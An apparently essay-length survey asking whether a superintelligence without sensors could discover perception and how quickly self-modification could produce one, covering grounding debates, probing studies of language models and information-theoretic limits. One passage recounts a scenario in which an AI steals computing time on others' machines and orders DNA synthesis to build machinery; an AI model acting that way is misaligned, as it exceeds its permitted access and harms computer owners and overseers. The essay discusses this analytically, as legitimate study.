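# Could a superintelligence without sensors discover perception, and how long would self-modification take to produce one?

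## The two questions and the terms they need

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) described such a system in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine". Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued ever since about how one might arise and how quickly. The idea raises two linked questions. The first is whether a highly intelligent system that starts with no senses could work out that there is something to perceive, and then build its own sense organs and the processing behind them. The second is how long a reasonably intelligent system that can change itself would need to become superintelligent.

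Perception requires both a sensor and perceptual processing, which everyday speech does not distinguish. A sensor is a physical part whose state changes with something outside the system and which the system can read, such as a retina, a microphone or a thermometer wired to a computer. Perceptual processing is the computation that turns raw sensor readings into usable features, objects and places. In animals, sensory cortex does much of it. The online post *Sensory modality for code* illustrates the difference with robot soccer. An overhead camera sends a computer a stream of signals, but those signals alone are not a sense, because something still has to find the ball and follow the robots. *Effects of Enhanced Senses for Designer Bodies*, from a 1999 discussion on the Extropians mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, makes the same distinction for human bodies. It says a person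 who wanted to see infrared could either translate it into the range that existing vision handles or set aside an unused part of the brain and train it for the new signal. Both options are separate from fitting the organ that detects infrared.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, added a further requirement in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000). He imagined a module that would detect features of program code much as visual cortex detects edges, and insisted that it would be useless without a larger system to form concepts from those features. He was using "sensory" loosely there, for perception of code. By 2002, in the mailing-list message *DGI Paper*, he was trying to reserve the word for information from sense organs that face the environment. The narrower usage suits the question about perception better, because a computer does not make contact with anything outside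 itself by inspecting its own program.

### The argument that a superintelligence could give itself senses

The argument is short enough to set out in numbered steps.

1. A superintelligence exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and designing mechanisms is intellectual work.
2. Senses and sensory cortex are mechanisms, and evolution produced them without foresight.
3. A designer with foresight and more than human skill can produce whatever a process without foresight produced.
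4. Therefore a superintelligence that began without senses could produce senses, along with the processing they need.

The first step is nearly true by definition. For the second, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) explains how natural selection's lack of foresight limits what it can build. Suppose the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depended on a separate gene, and each gene occurred in 20% of a population. The chance of one animal inheriting all five would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Natural selection therefore cannot assemble a complex organ all at once, because each part has to be useful for some other reason before the next can build on it. A human planner can design all five parts together, even if none works until the last is in place.

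The problem is in the third step. Evolution acted without a plan, but on animals that were in constant contact with the world. Every light-sensitive patch of skin that natural selection kept had already worked, in real light, on an animal whose survival partly depended on it. Human engineers could already see and hear when they built cameras and microphones, which took them far less time than evolution took to produce eyes and ears. Neither example shows a designer without senses producing them. To get from these examples to its conclusion, the argument needs four more premises, which it leaves unstated.

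One is that the system has some reason to suspect an outside world. A mind that lacks a sense may not notice the lack. In a footnote to his 2000 message, Yudkowsky mentions case studies of patients who lost their visual cortex and no longer knew that sight existed, though he had only read about them in books and was reluctant to believe them. On the Extropians list in 2001, Lee Daniel Crocker asked whether a blind physicist could reason about sight. Molloy (2001), in *Non-sensory experiences*, replied that only a physicist who had once experienced sight or something analogous to it could. That seems too strong, since a physicist can calculate the path of a light ray without ever having seen one. But the blind physicist's case is also much easier than that of a system without sensors, because the physicist can hear and touch and has colleagues who talk about light.

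Perception also requires physical contact with the outside world. Reasoning may lead the system to suspect that such a world exists, and may even suggest what it is like, but reasoning alone cannot create a causal link to it. Some part of the system must already vary with outside events in a way the system can read, or the system must be able to acquire such a part.

Acquiring a sensor depends on a third premise, that the system can build parts or recruit them. If the system designs an eye, somebody or something still has to make it. Recruiting means using a component that exists for another purpose as a sensor, which is much easier for the system than manufacturing one.

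The fourth premise is that the system can tell when a new sense works. An engineer can test a camera by comparing the picture with the scene in front of her. A system with no other sense can't make that comparison, so it has to rely on indirect checks, such as whether patterns in early readings predict later ones, or whether the readings change when the system acts.

The argument concludes only that such a system could produce senses, not that it would want them. In *The Senses Have no Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1997) expected advanced minds to want less sensing. He argued that senses evolved for a wild world, and that once interactions become exchanges of information, there is little reason to look at a screen through artificial eyes when the data could go straight in. That is a fair point about the screen, but data about the physical world must still come from an instrument somewhere.

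### Three starting points

Discussions of a mind without senses tend to slide between three quite different systems.

A sealed system receives no input after it starts running. It may contain its own program and whatever else its builders put into it, and it may do mathematics for as long as its power lasts. Outside events never change any state that it can read, so all its evidence about the world dates from before it started. The problem of discovery is hardest for a sealed system, and the problem of construction may be insoluble unless the system can act on the world without ever learning the result.

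A text-only system has learned from stored writing but has no camera, microphone or other live instrument. It does not need to discover perception, because people who could see have already described eyes, light, lenses and the visual cortex, sometimes in enough detail to copy. The open question is whether the system can turn those descriptions into a working organ and use its output. AI researchers have long disagreed about how much of the world words alone can convey. *Post-Embodied AI*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes one camp that wanted to write out the common-sense facts a human learns through having a body. Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried this in formal logic, while Chris McKinstry preferred plain English. Another camp thought an AI could learn what it needed by conversing with humans. Conversation is a live channel of a sort, but the words the AI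 receives report what a person has already perceived.

A machine can be both "sealed" and "text-only." If engineers train a model on a library and then cut every connection, the model receives no further input but still contains the information that an outside world exists. The pure case of discovery requires a sealed system whose builders also left out all information about the world, and such a system is harder to imagine than it may seem.

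The remaining starting point is a system whose hardware the world affects through channels that nobody labelled as sensors. A clock circuit that runs slightly faster or slower with temperature is one such channel, if the system can read the difference. The system receives an unlabelled signal, which is a stream of readings with no information about what produced it or how it is encoded. The characters in Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* face this problem when they receive a long string of bits. They guess that it is a flat picture in four colours, then notice that neighbouring cells differ by unequal amounts in the horizontal and vertical directions, which a picture on a symmetrical grid should not show. They also find a way of reading the bits as numbers that makes neighbouring cells as alike as possible, and new bits keep confirming it. This checks perception using only the signal,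 but the story is fiction and Yudkowsky chose a signal that had structure to find.

Evidence about one of these systems is weak evidence about the others. A language model that explains how a retina works is evidence of what writing contains, not of what a sealed system could infer. An experiment in which a circuit picks up a stray radio signal would be evidence about unlabelled channels, but it would be relevant to sealed systems only by suggesting that they are hard to build. All three cases also raise the question of whether a mind with no senses could become highly intelligent. Yudkowsky doubts this in his 2002 paper, arguing that the senses are a necessary part of human thought.

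### From human level to superintelligence

The question about time concerns self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, parameters, design or hardware, or builds a successor. Yudkowsky's 2002 mailing-list message *Seed AI milestones* distinguished ordinary learning from deliberate changes that a system makes to itself. It also distinguished changes to the system's mental contents from changes to its source code. Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each gain makes the system better at finding the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the phrase more broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon peter out.

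Good's 1965 paper contains the founding argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. As Ord points out, the argument relies on repetition, with one system building a second, which builds a third, each better at building than the last. Like the argument about perception, it starts from the idea that a superior intellect is a superior designer.

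Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have questioned Good's "unquestionably". The doubtful assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in a system's intelligence yields a comparable increase in the intelligence of the next system it can design. Yudkowsky describes three outcomes, depending on how much improvement each round of work produces. In a "fizzle", each round produces less than the one before, and progress converges on a ceiling. In "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, perhaps until it doubles in size in somewhere between a month and a year. In an "explosion", one system quickly uses its gains to improve itself further and gets ahead of everyone else.

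The speed of self-improvement depends on both the size of the gains and the generation time, which is how long one system takes to produce a better one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942, though he does not offer it as an argument by analogy. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the total doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second, some 1,200 times faster.

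Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how long it takes in calendar time. The standard categories come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories do not cover a takeoff of three weeks. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* finds his case unpersuasive and places its weakest point in the period before what Bostrom calls crossover, after which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

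A worked example in the notes shows how weak the feedback can be before crossover. If Google makes web search 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 0.05% sooner. Google's products would have to take over a large part of its employees' work before the feedback sped up improvement much.

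The start and end of a takeoff are both hard to date. Tyler, in a talk on how quickly machine intelligence might advance, objects that the "seed" will in practice be an existing company full of people and machines. If Google produced the first system to take off, the takeoff might be dated from the company's founding, and would already have been under way for years with few visible results. Starting at "human-level AI" helps only if people agree on what that is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both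 describe something like human-level AI, yet the dates are 69 years apart, longer than most of the takeoffs people want to measure. The most useful start is a system at roughly the level of a capable human researcher that can modify itself, and the end is a system that meets the definition of superintelligence.

### Where the questions meet

Building a sense is one case of self-modification. It changes the system's hardware, adds code to process the sensor's readings, and requires the system to learn what those readings mean. Anything that limits self-modification in general, such as a shortage of parts or the lack of a reliable test, also limits building a sense.

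Contact with the world may in turn limit how fast every other kind of self-modification can go. In a 1999 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a system that understands and rewrites its own source code. He expected it to redesign itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to build new infrastructure quickly. His 2013 explosion scenario follows a similar sequence. The AI first makes the gains that need no factory, by rewriting its software and buying or stealing time on other people's computers. When those gains run out, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which return finished molecules within 72 hours, and uses the products to make better machinery. That turnaround is quick for laboratory work but very slow by a computer's standards. The scenario also assumes that the AI has email, suppliers and some way of finding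 out whether the molecules worked. These make up much of what the argument about perception leaves unstated.

In Ord's growth equations, progress can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and delays from physical steps hinder that. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection less formally, that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. The length of the wait depends on what a system is trying to improve. A sealed system can check a proof or compare the speed of two pieces of its own code without outside help, and could repeat such tests very quickly. But it would need good instruments to find out whether a new chip design survives manufacture. A system that reads those instruments directly will wait less for each result than one that relies on people to run the tests and type in the answers.

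## Whether a mind without senses could be highly intelligent

The argument that a superintelligence could give itself senses assumes a system that is already superintelligent without them. If intelligence cannot develop without perception, no such system could exist. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper offers a detailed theory of why perception might be necessary, and philosophers and roboticists have reached similar conclusions for other reasons. Language models trained only on text provide some evidence on the question.

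### Perception as the raw material of thought

Yudkowsky divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below. The lowest is code, or neurons in a human. The next is sensory modalities such as sight and hearing, followed by concepts, and then thoughts, which combine concepts much as sentences combine words. The highest is deliberation, a sequence of thoughts that solves a problem. Nearly everything he writes about sensory modalities concerns perceptual processing rather than sensors.

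He describes this processing as layers of feature detectors. About 105 million light-sensitive cells in a human eye feed an optic nerve with only about a million fibres, so the retina must condense what it receives. It first converts raw brightness into differences between the centre of each small patch and its surroundings. Later layers use those differences to find edges and movement, and the visual cortex extracts orientation, colour and depth. The result stays stable even when the raw signal changes. If you tilt a chess pawn, the light reaching your retina changes, but you still see the same pawn.

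Yudkowsky thinks the layers also work in reverse. He asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. When he tried it, he saw a glass pyramid, noticed that its edges would be sharp, and rounded them off, all in under a second. He attributes this to "feature controllers", which do the opposite of feature detectors. In his account, an instruction such as "pyramid" passes down through the layers, and each layer adds detail until there is an image for the detectors to inspect. As suggestive evidence, he notes that in a cat, about a million fibres run from the brain's visual relay station to the visual cortex and about ten million run back, and that brain imaging shows that imagining something activates the primary visual cortex. He acknowledges that the neuroscience of the time was compatible with feature controllers but did not establish that they exist.

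In this theory, concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from similar experiences. The concept "red" lets a person recognise a red object and also imagine red grass. Much of thinking consists of using concepts to build a mental image and looking at the result. For example, if one runner overtakes another on the way to a town, the overtaker is now closer to the town. A mind can see this by picturing the runners, but without imagery it would need a stored rule for this and countless others like it. Yudkowsky compares a mind that relies on such rules to a programmer who doesn't know how addition works and stores the sum of every pair of 32-bit numbers, which would take 18 billion billion entries.

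He also appeals to the history of AI. Early researchers tried to build intelligence without senses, and "we tried it and it didn't work". He admits that this argument is far too general, because those researchers had also tried AI that couldn't recognise faces or walk on two legs. The failures he had in mind were mostly programs made of hand-written symbols. Language models trained on text alone have since done much that those programs could not, so the historical argument is now much weaker. His theory about imagery could still hold if such models form internal layouts that serve some of the same functions as imagery.

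Yudkowsky recommended starting an AI in complex virtual environments, inside the computer but outside the AI, with senses designed for those environments rather than human eyes. His examples were colliding billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board, and program code. The lowest sensory layer would receive the true state of the simulated world, so the AI would not have to reconstruct objects from reflected light.

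Yudkowsky concluded that such senses should be built to recognise the same thing under changing conditions, a rule he took from research on colour vision. The light that natural surfaces reflect varies along five to seven dimensions, so the three kinds of colour receptor in a human eye cannot tell all surfaces apart. But natural daylight varied along only three dimensions in 622 measurements taken in different weather and at different times of day. Three kinds of receptor are therefore just enough for a surface to look the same colour at noon and at sunset.

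An AI raised on a simulated Go board would have perceptual processing but no sensor, because nothing outside the computer would affect what it perceived. So even if Yudkowsky is right that intelligence needs perception, it may not need contact with the physical world. A sealed system could meet his requirement if its builders included a rich enough virtual environment. The system would then also contain whatever they put into that environment, such as Newton's laws in a simulation of billiard balls.

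### The symbol grounding problem

A different objection concerns meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad considered programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The rules depend only on the symbols' shapes, so a program can process the word "horse" correctly without anything in it connecting the word to horses. The meaning of the output comes from the people who interpret it. The philosopher John Searle had made a similar point by imagining himself in a room, following rules for answering Chinese messages. His replies could be perfect even though he understood no Chinese.

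Harnad's own example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unknown words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as scholars who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a first language, and he considered a computer closer to that learner.

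One reply is to connect the program to a camera. Harnad answered that this leaves most of the work undone, since something still has to pick out the objects that the symbols refer to. He proposed building meaning up from perception in stages:

1. The system keeps copies of the shapes that objects project onto its sensors. By comparing these copies, it can tell whether two things look alike.
2. From many examples, it learns which features reliably separate horses from everything else. A neural network could do this learning.
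3. It attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features, and does the same for "stripes".
4. It combines the names. If a zebra is a horse with stripes, the system can recognise its first zebra from the description alone.

Only a small part of a vocabulary needs to be grounded directly. Harnad (2024) reports in *Language Writ Large* that about 1,000 words are enough to define the rest of a dictionary, and that many different sets of 1,000 would work. But he argues that a language model has not grounded a single word. He calls its words "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words depend on the experience of its compilers.

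Researchers disagree about whether the grounding problem applies to language models at all. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's original target was symbolic AI, and language models are neural networks. That weakens his 1990 argument, though the networks he had in mind were to learn from sensory images, and a text-only model gets only words. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal forms, and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued the opposite in 2020, using a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people. The octopus learns to predict the messages and could perhaps impersonate one of the people, but Bender and Koller hold that it would never grasp what the words mean. The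 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided".

The dispute matters less than it might seem for superintelligence, which is defined by the intellectual work a system can do. Harnad grants that GPT-4 can do an astounding amount with language, though he denies that it understands any. To rule out a superintelligence without senses, he would have to show that a lack of grounding makes a system fail at that work. An ungrounded system clearly fails at some tasks, such as picking out a zebra in a field, but those tasks need a sensor in any case.

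### Arguments for and against a body

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected ungrounded systems to fail in practice. His "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that an intelligent system must get its knowledge through physical sensors and express its goals through physical action. He argued that a robot that can look again has little use for an elaborate internal description, because "the world is its own best model". Two of his robots, the toy cars Tom and Jerry, wandered, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects. Each used four one-bit infrared sensors and a program that fit on a single 256-gate chip.

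Brooks also argued from the history of life that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do both. Single-celled organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago by his estimate, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He considered whether the same dates could mean that symbols were the decisive invention and engineers could start with them, but rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

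Neither argument settles whether a mind without senses could be highly intelligent. The dates show how long natural selection took to reach each stage, but they don't show that a designer has to go through the same stages. The comparison between robots is better evidence, but it concerns getting around a room, which requires up-to-date sensing much more than proving theorems does.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the objection further, suggesting that logical, detached thought might derive from bodily skills and depend on their guidance. His main example was pattern recognition. He argued that people grasp a whole first, and that this determines how they see its parts. The same hazy film looks like dust on an apple they think is wax and like moisture on one they think is fresh. Similarly, he argued, if you reach for water and get a mouthful of milk,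 you taste neither until you find the right expectation. Dreyfus thought such expectations came from having a body that moves and handles things, and that no digital computer running explicit rules could reproduce them, even if it had wheels and arms.

Dreyfus was right about much of the AI of his day. By *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he thought the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed and was over, and few would now disagree. But he also took speech recognition as a leading example of what computers could not do without a body, and wrote that no one knew how to begin building a machine that could take dictation. Ordinary phones now do it. Neural networks learned from large numbers of recordings to interpret a sound in light of the words around it, so at least some of the expectations he described do not require a body, although learning them did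 require recordings made with microphones.

Moravec held almost the opposite view to Dreyfus. He expected competing robots to convert their limbs and sense organs into computing elements, because thinking would benefit them more than physical action. A human mind among them would be at a disadvantage, since it would have to translate all data into something it could see or touch and then back again. Giving up the senses might free a lot of computing capacity. By Yudkowsky's figures, vision alone takes up about half of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, in nonhuman primates.

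Moravec thought that human minds need at least the illusion of a body. He wrote that a person begins to hallucinate after twelve hours in a dark, silent flotation tank. He saw this as a fact about humans rather than minds in general, and gave a chess program as a counterexample. He called the program "pure mind" because it has no information about wooden pieces or tournament lights and works only with a compact mathematical description of positions and moves.

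The chess program is a good but narrow example of intelligence without senses. It works because the rules of chess define the game completely. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if someone replaced every label in a program that stores facts about the world with a random code, nobody could tell which code had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". After the same replacement, a program containing the rules of arithmetic would still be recognisable from the pattern of those rules. Formal subjects can therefore be studied without a connection to the outside world. Moravec's robots are less helpful examples because they use their senses to learn about the world before discarding them.

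### What text-only models learn about colour and space

A language model trained only on text has never seen a red object. If its internal representation of colour words still resembles human colour vision, then a system can acquire some of the structure of perception without a sensor.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested this with three early language models. They used 330 colour chips, each named by 51 American English speakers, and kept the 18 most common colour words. They located the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look to people. Each language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, so the distances between its colour words can also be measured. The researchers obtained these lists by putting every colour word into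 the same 366 sentence templates, which kept differences in context from affecting the result.

The researchers first checked whether words that lay close together in a model stood for colours that look alike. In the best layer of the model BERT, the rank correlation was 0.24. This roughly means that, given two pairs of colours, the model and human vision agree about 62% of the time on which pair is more alike, compared with 50% by chance. The match was loose but real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23.

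In the second test, they fitted a linear formula that predicted a chip's position in colour space from the model's numbers. With the score for shuffled colours subtracted, the best results were 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, out of a possible 1. These look far more impressive, but simple methods based on which words occur near each other reached 0.70 to 0.72. One likely reason all the methods scored well is that the researchers represented each chip by averaging the numbers for the colour words, weighted by how often the 51 speakers had used each word for that chip, so the weights already contained information about what people saw.

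Newer models show clearer layouts. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the distances between a model's representations at each layer, used them to draw a two-dimensional map, and compared it with a map based on human similarity judgements. Colours formed a wheel and musical tones an arc. Tastes and emotions also fell into roughly the human arrangement. Most of these patterns were weak in the early layers, clearest in the middle and weaker again towards the end, but the layout of emotions lasted longer.

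The colour and pitch results should count for less because the prompts already contained the coordinates. The researchers described colours by hexadecimal codes such as #9B081A, which state the amounts of red, green and blue, and tones by their frequency in hertz. The models turned these coordinates into something closer to the human arrangement. The taste and emotion prompts used names, which gave no such help, but the taste results were noisier. Singh and Chopra themselves warn that a similar layout is not evidence of human-like perception.

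*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used verbal descriptions of colours instead and found the same rise and fall. The best match with CIELAB was three to four times higher when a description contained a basic colour word, as in "bright red", than when it did not, as in "dull teal". The likeness to human vision thus depends heavily on the colour words that people use most consistently. The study attributes the fall in later layers to the model's task of predicting the next word, since similarity between colours helps with that only up to a point.

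In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used a similar method to study places. They gave the Llama 2 models place names and trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict each location from the model's internal state. The probes did well for places across the world and the United States, and many readers took this as evidence that the models contained a map.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of that success came from spelling, since a place whose name ends in "-grad" is more likely to be in eastern Europe than in Texas. For world and US places, spelling alone accounted for half to two-thirds of the probes' raw score. The probes still recovered 63% to 77% of the variation in location that spelling left unexplained, so they captured information about the places beyond their names. Both results can hold at once. For example, if spelling explains 50% of the variation and the probe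 explains 85%, spelling accounts for more than half of the probe's score, yet the probe has captured 35 of the remaining 50 points.

The result for New York City was much weaker. The smaller Llama model explained only about 22% of the variation, and the recheck could not separate knowledge of the city from clues in the names. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the training. This is roughly what one would expect of a system that learned geography by reading, because people write far more about where Paris is than about where one street lies relative to another.

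Evidence about directions and the positions of objects is thinner. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes to read the positions of objects from a model's internal state. It compared simple linear probes with more flexible ones, because a small gap in performance would indicate that the model represents space directly and the probe doesn't have to compute the positions itself. Such experiments show what information a model contains, but not that it could find its way around a room.

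### Sensory information without sensors

The obvious objection to all these results is that the structure came from people. Writers could see colours and travel between cities, and their sentences recorded what they found. In the 2026 blog post *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad says that language models "cheat" by using crib notes from countless speakers who had experienced the world.

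Research on word statistics supports this explanation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) notes that how often two words occur together can depend on the distance between the things they name. January appears with February more often than with July, for example, and the pattern wraps round at the end of the year. The study proves that a simple model trained on such statistics will arrange the months in a circle, and it finds similar circles in large language models. By the same reasoning, historical dates form a curved line and places form a curved sheet. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) accordingly argues that being able to read a location out of a language model does not show that the model has a working model of the world. It uses word vectors learned from Wikipedia as a baseline. Like fastText, these represent each word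 by one fixed list of numbers.

Text-only models do rely on other people's observations, as does a person who reads about Australia, but this doesn't reduce what the models can do. They show that a good deal of sensory information survives in writing and that a system with no sensors of its own can recover part of it. This is evidence that intelligence is possible without sensors, but it isn't evidence about a mind that has never had sensory information from anyone.

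A sealed system with no senses, whose builders also left out all information about the world, could still become very good at chess, logic and mathematics, where the rules are enough to check an answer. But a superintelligence would also have to excel at medicine, engineering and history, and the system could not learn from proofs alone that lungs or bridges exist. Strictly, then, it would not yet be a superintelligence, though it might be able to become one quickly if it were given information. Until then, it could learn about the outside world only by inference from its own program, its hardware and mathematics.

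## What a system with no input could work out

About a thousand years ago, in the passages collected as *Selections on the Floating Man*, Avicenna described a man who comes into existence fully formed, sees and hears nothing, and has his limbs spread so that no part of him touches another. Avicenna thought this man would be certain that he existed, but would not affirm that he had a heart or a brain, or that anything existed outside him. In *Ibn Sīnā on Floating Man Arguments*, Alwishah (2013) reads a later version as adding that the man knows he is unaware of his body. It is hard to see how he could know that without already having some idea of a body, or how a system with no input could know that it lacks perception without already having some idea of perception.

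In his *Treatise on Sensations* (1754), the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac imagined a mind with some input, a statue that comes to life with only a sense of smell. When it smells a rose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, it takes itself to be the smell, because it has no notion of anything else. Even with hearing and sight, the statue has no idea of an outside object until it can touch things. When it touches its own chest, it feels solidity in both hand and chest. When it touches something else, it feels solidity only in the hand and concludes that another solid thing exists. Condillac's statue has to learn even how to reason from experience, whereas a superintelligence could already reason and could ask what was causing the smell.

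### Two limits on thought alone

Information theory limits what a sealed system can find out about any particular fact outside it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the rule, known as the data processing inequality:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

W is the outside fact, X is the data the system starts with, and Y is anything it computes from X. The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Computing Y from X can preserve or lose information about W, but it can't add any.

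Suppose someone outside has tossed a coin 100 times and written down the results. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the system's chance of guessing the right one is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1.3 million trillion trillion. Thinking for a billion years would not improve that chance, because the system would go through exactly the same steps however the coin had landed. It could print every sequence, including the correct one, but it would have no way to tell which one was correct. If the builders had stored the first 40 results in its memory, the chance would rise to 2⁻⁶⁰ and stay there.

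A separate limit applies to everything the system produces, whatever it is about. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Applying a computation f to x can increase this only slightly:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant. Anyone who had a sealed system's starting program and knew how many steps it had run could recreate its present state exactly. The shortest description of that state is therefore no longer than the program plus the running time, give or take a constant. If the program takes up one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and runs for 10³⁰ steps, writing down the number of steps takes only about 100 more bits and a small overhead. A built-in source of random numbers would make the output longer to describe, but no more informative about the coins.

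### Why computation still produces knowledge

A chess program can learn a great deal by practising, even though the limit on description length seems to rule this out. AlphaZero, which DeepMind's researchers described in 2018, started with the rules of chess and no human games, played against itself, and became better than any human. The trained program stores megabytes of learned detail about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. By Kolmogorov's measure, however, it contains hardly more information than the rules and the learning method, which are both short.

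Finzi and colleagues attribute the puzzle to an assumption in the classical theory, that the observer has unlimited computing power. To such an observer, the rules of chess already give the best move in every position. A real player has to work the moves out, and the results are worth keeping. The researchers therefore propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, for observers with limited time. It considers every program P that can predict the data X within a time limit, and selects the one that minimises

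|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the selected program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The rest of the data's information looks random to that observer.

The researchers tested the idea on cellular automata, using rows of 64 cells that are each on or off. A rule updates every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They applied each rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns, the models quickly learned the little structure there was. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked like noise. On rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned much more structure.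 All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a limited observer can learn from its output.

The Game of Life, a similar system on a two-dimensional grid, produces "gliders" that travel across the grid and collide with other patterns. An observer without the computing power to calculate every step can still make predictions by learning the types of object and what happens when they meet, even though these objects appear nowhere in the rules. With enough computing power, an observer may not need them. In a further test on rule 54, models that worked through the intermediate rows improved abruptly once they had enough computing power, and the measured structure dropped, probably because they had learned the simple rule itself.

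Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited observer can extract from data. It does not measure whether that structure is useful for a given task, and the data processing inequality still holds. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore separates this structure from the information that an agent's state contains about its environment. By thinking, a sealed system could enormously increase the structure it extracts, but its information about the coin tosses would stay at zero.

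Thought alone can achieve the most in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after running several independent checkers. Nobody could read the whole proof, but accepting it doesn't require trusting Claude. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small section of Lean called the kernel tests each step against basic logical axioms, and programmers have written versions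 of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

A sealed system could in principle find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without mathematical talent by listing every valid proof in order of length, but the search would take impossibly long. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks to find it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

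The proof relied on human knowledge and guidance, though. Claude had learned from human writing, and the proof builds on Mathlib's library of formal mathematics. Alpöge also directed the search towards certain approaches, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is good evidence of what thought and formal checking can achieve together, but weaker evidence of how long a system without that help would take to reach the same point.

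### Learning from self-made problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play from board games to programming by having a language model set puzzles for itself. Each puzzle involved a program, an input and an output, and the model had to work out one of them from the others. Running the code in Python showed whether the answer was right. The model got no reward for proposing a puzzle that it always or never solved. Otherwise the reward was 1 minus its success rate, so it was highest for puzzles the model rarely solved.

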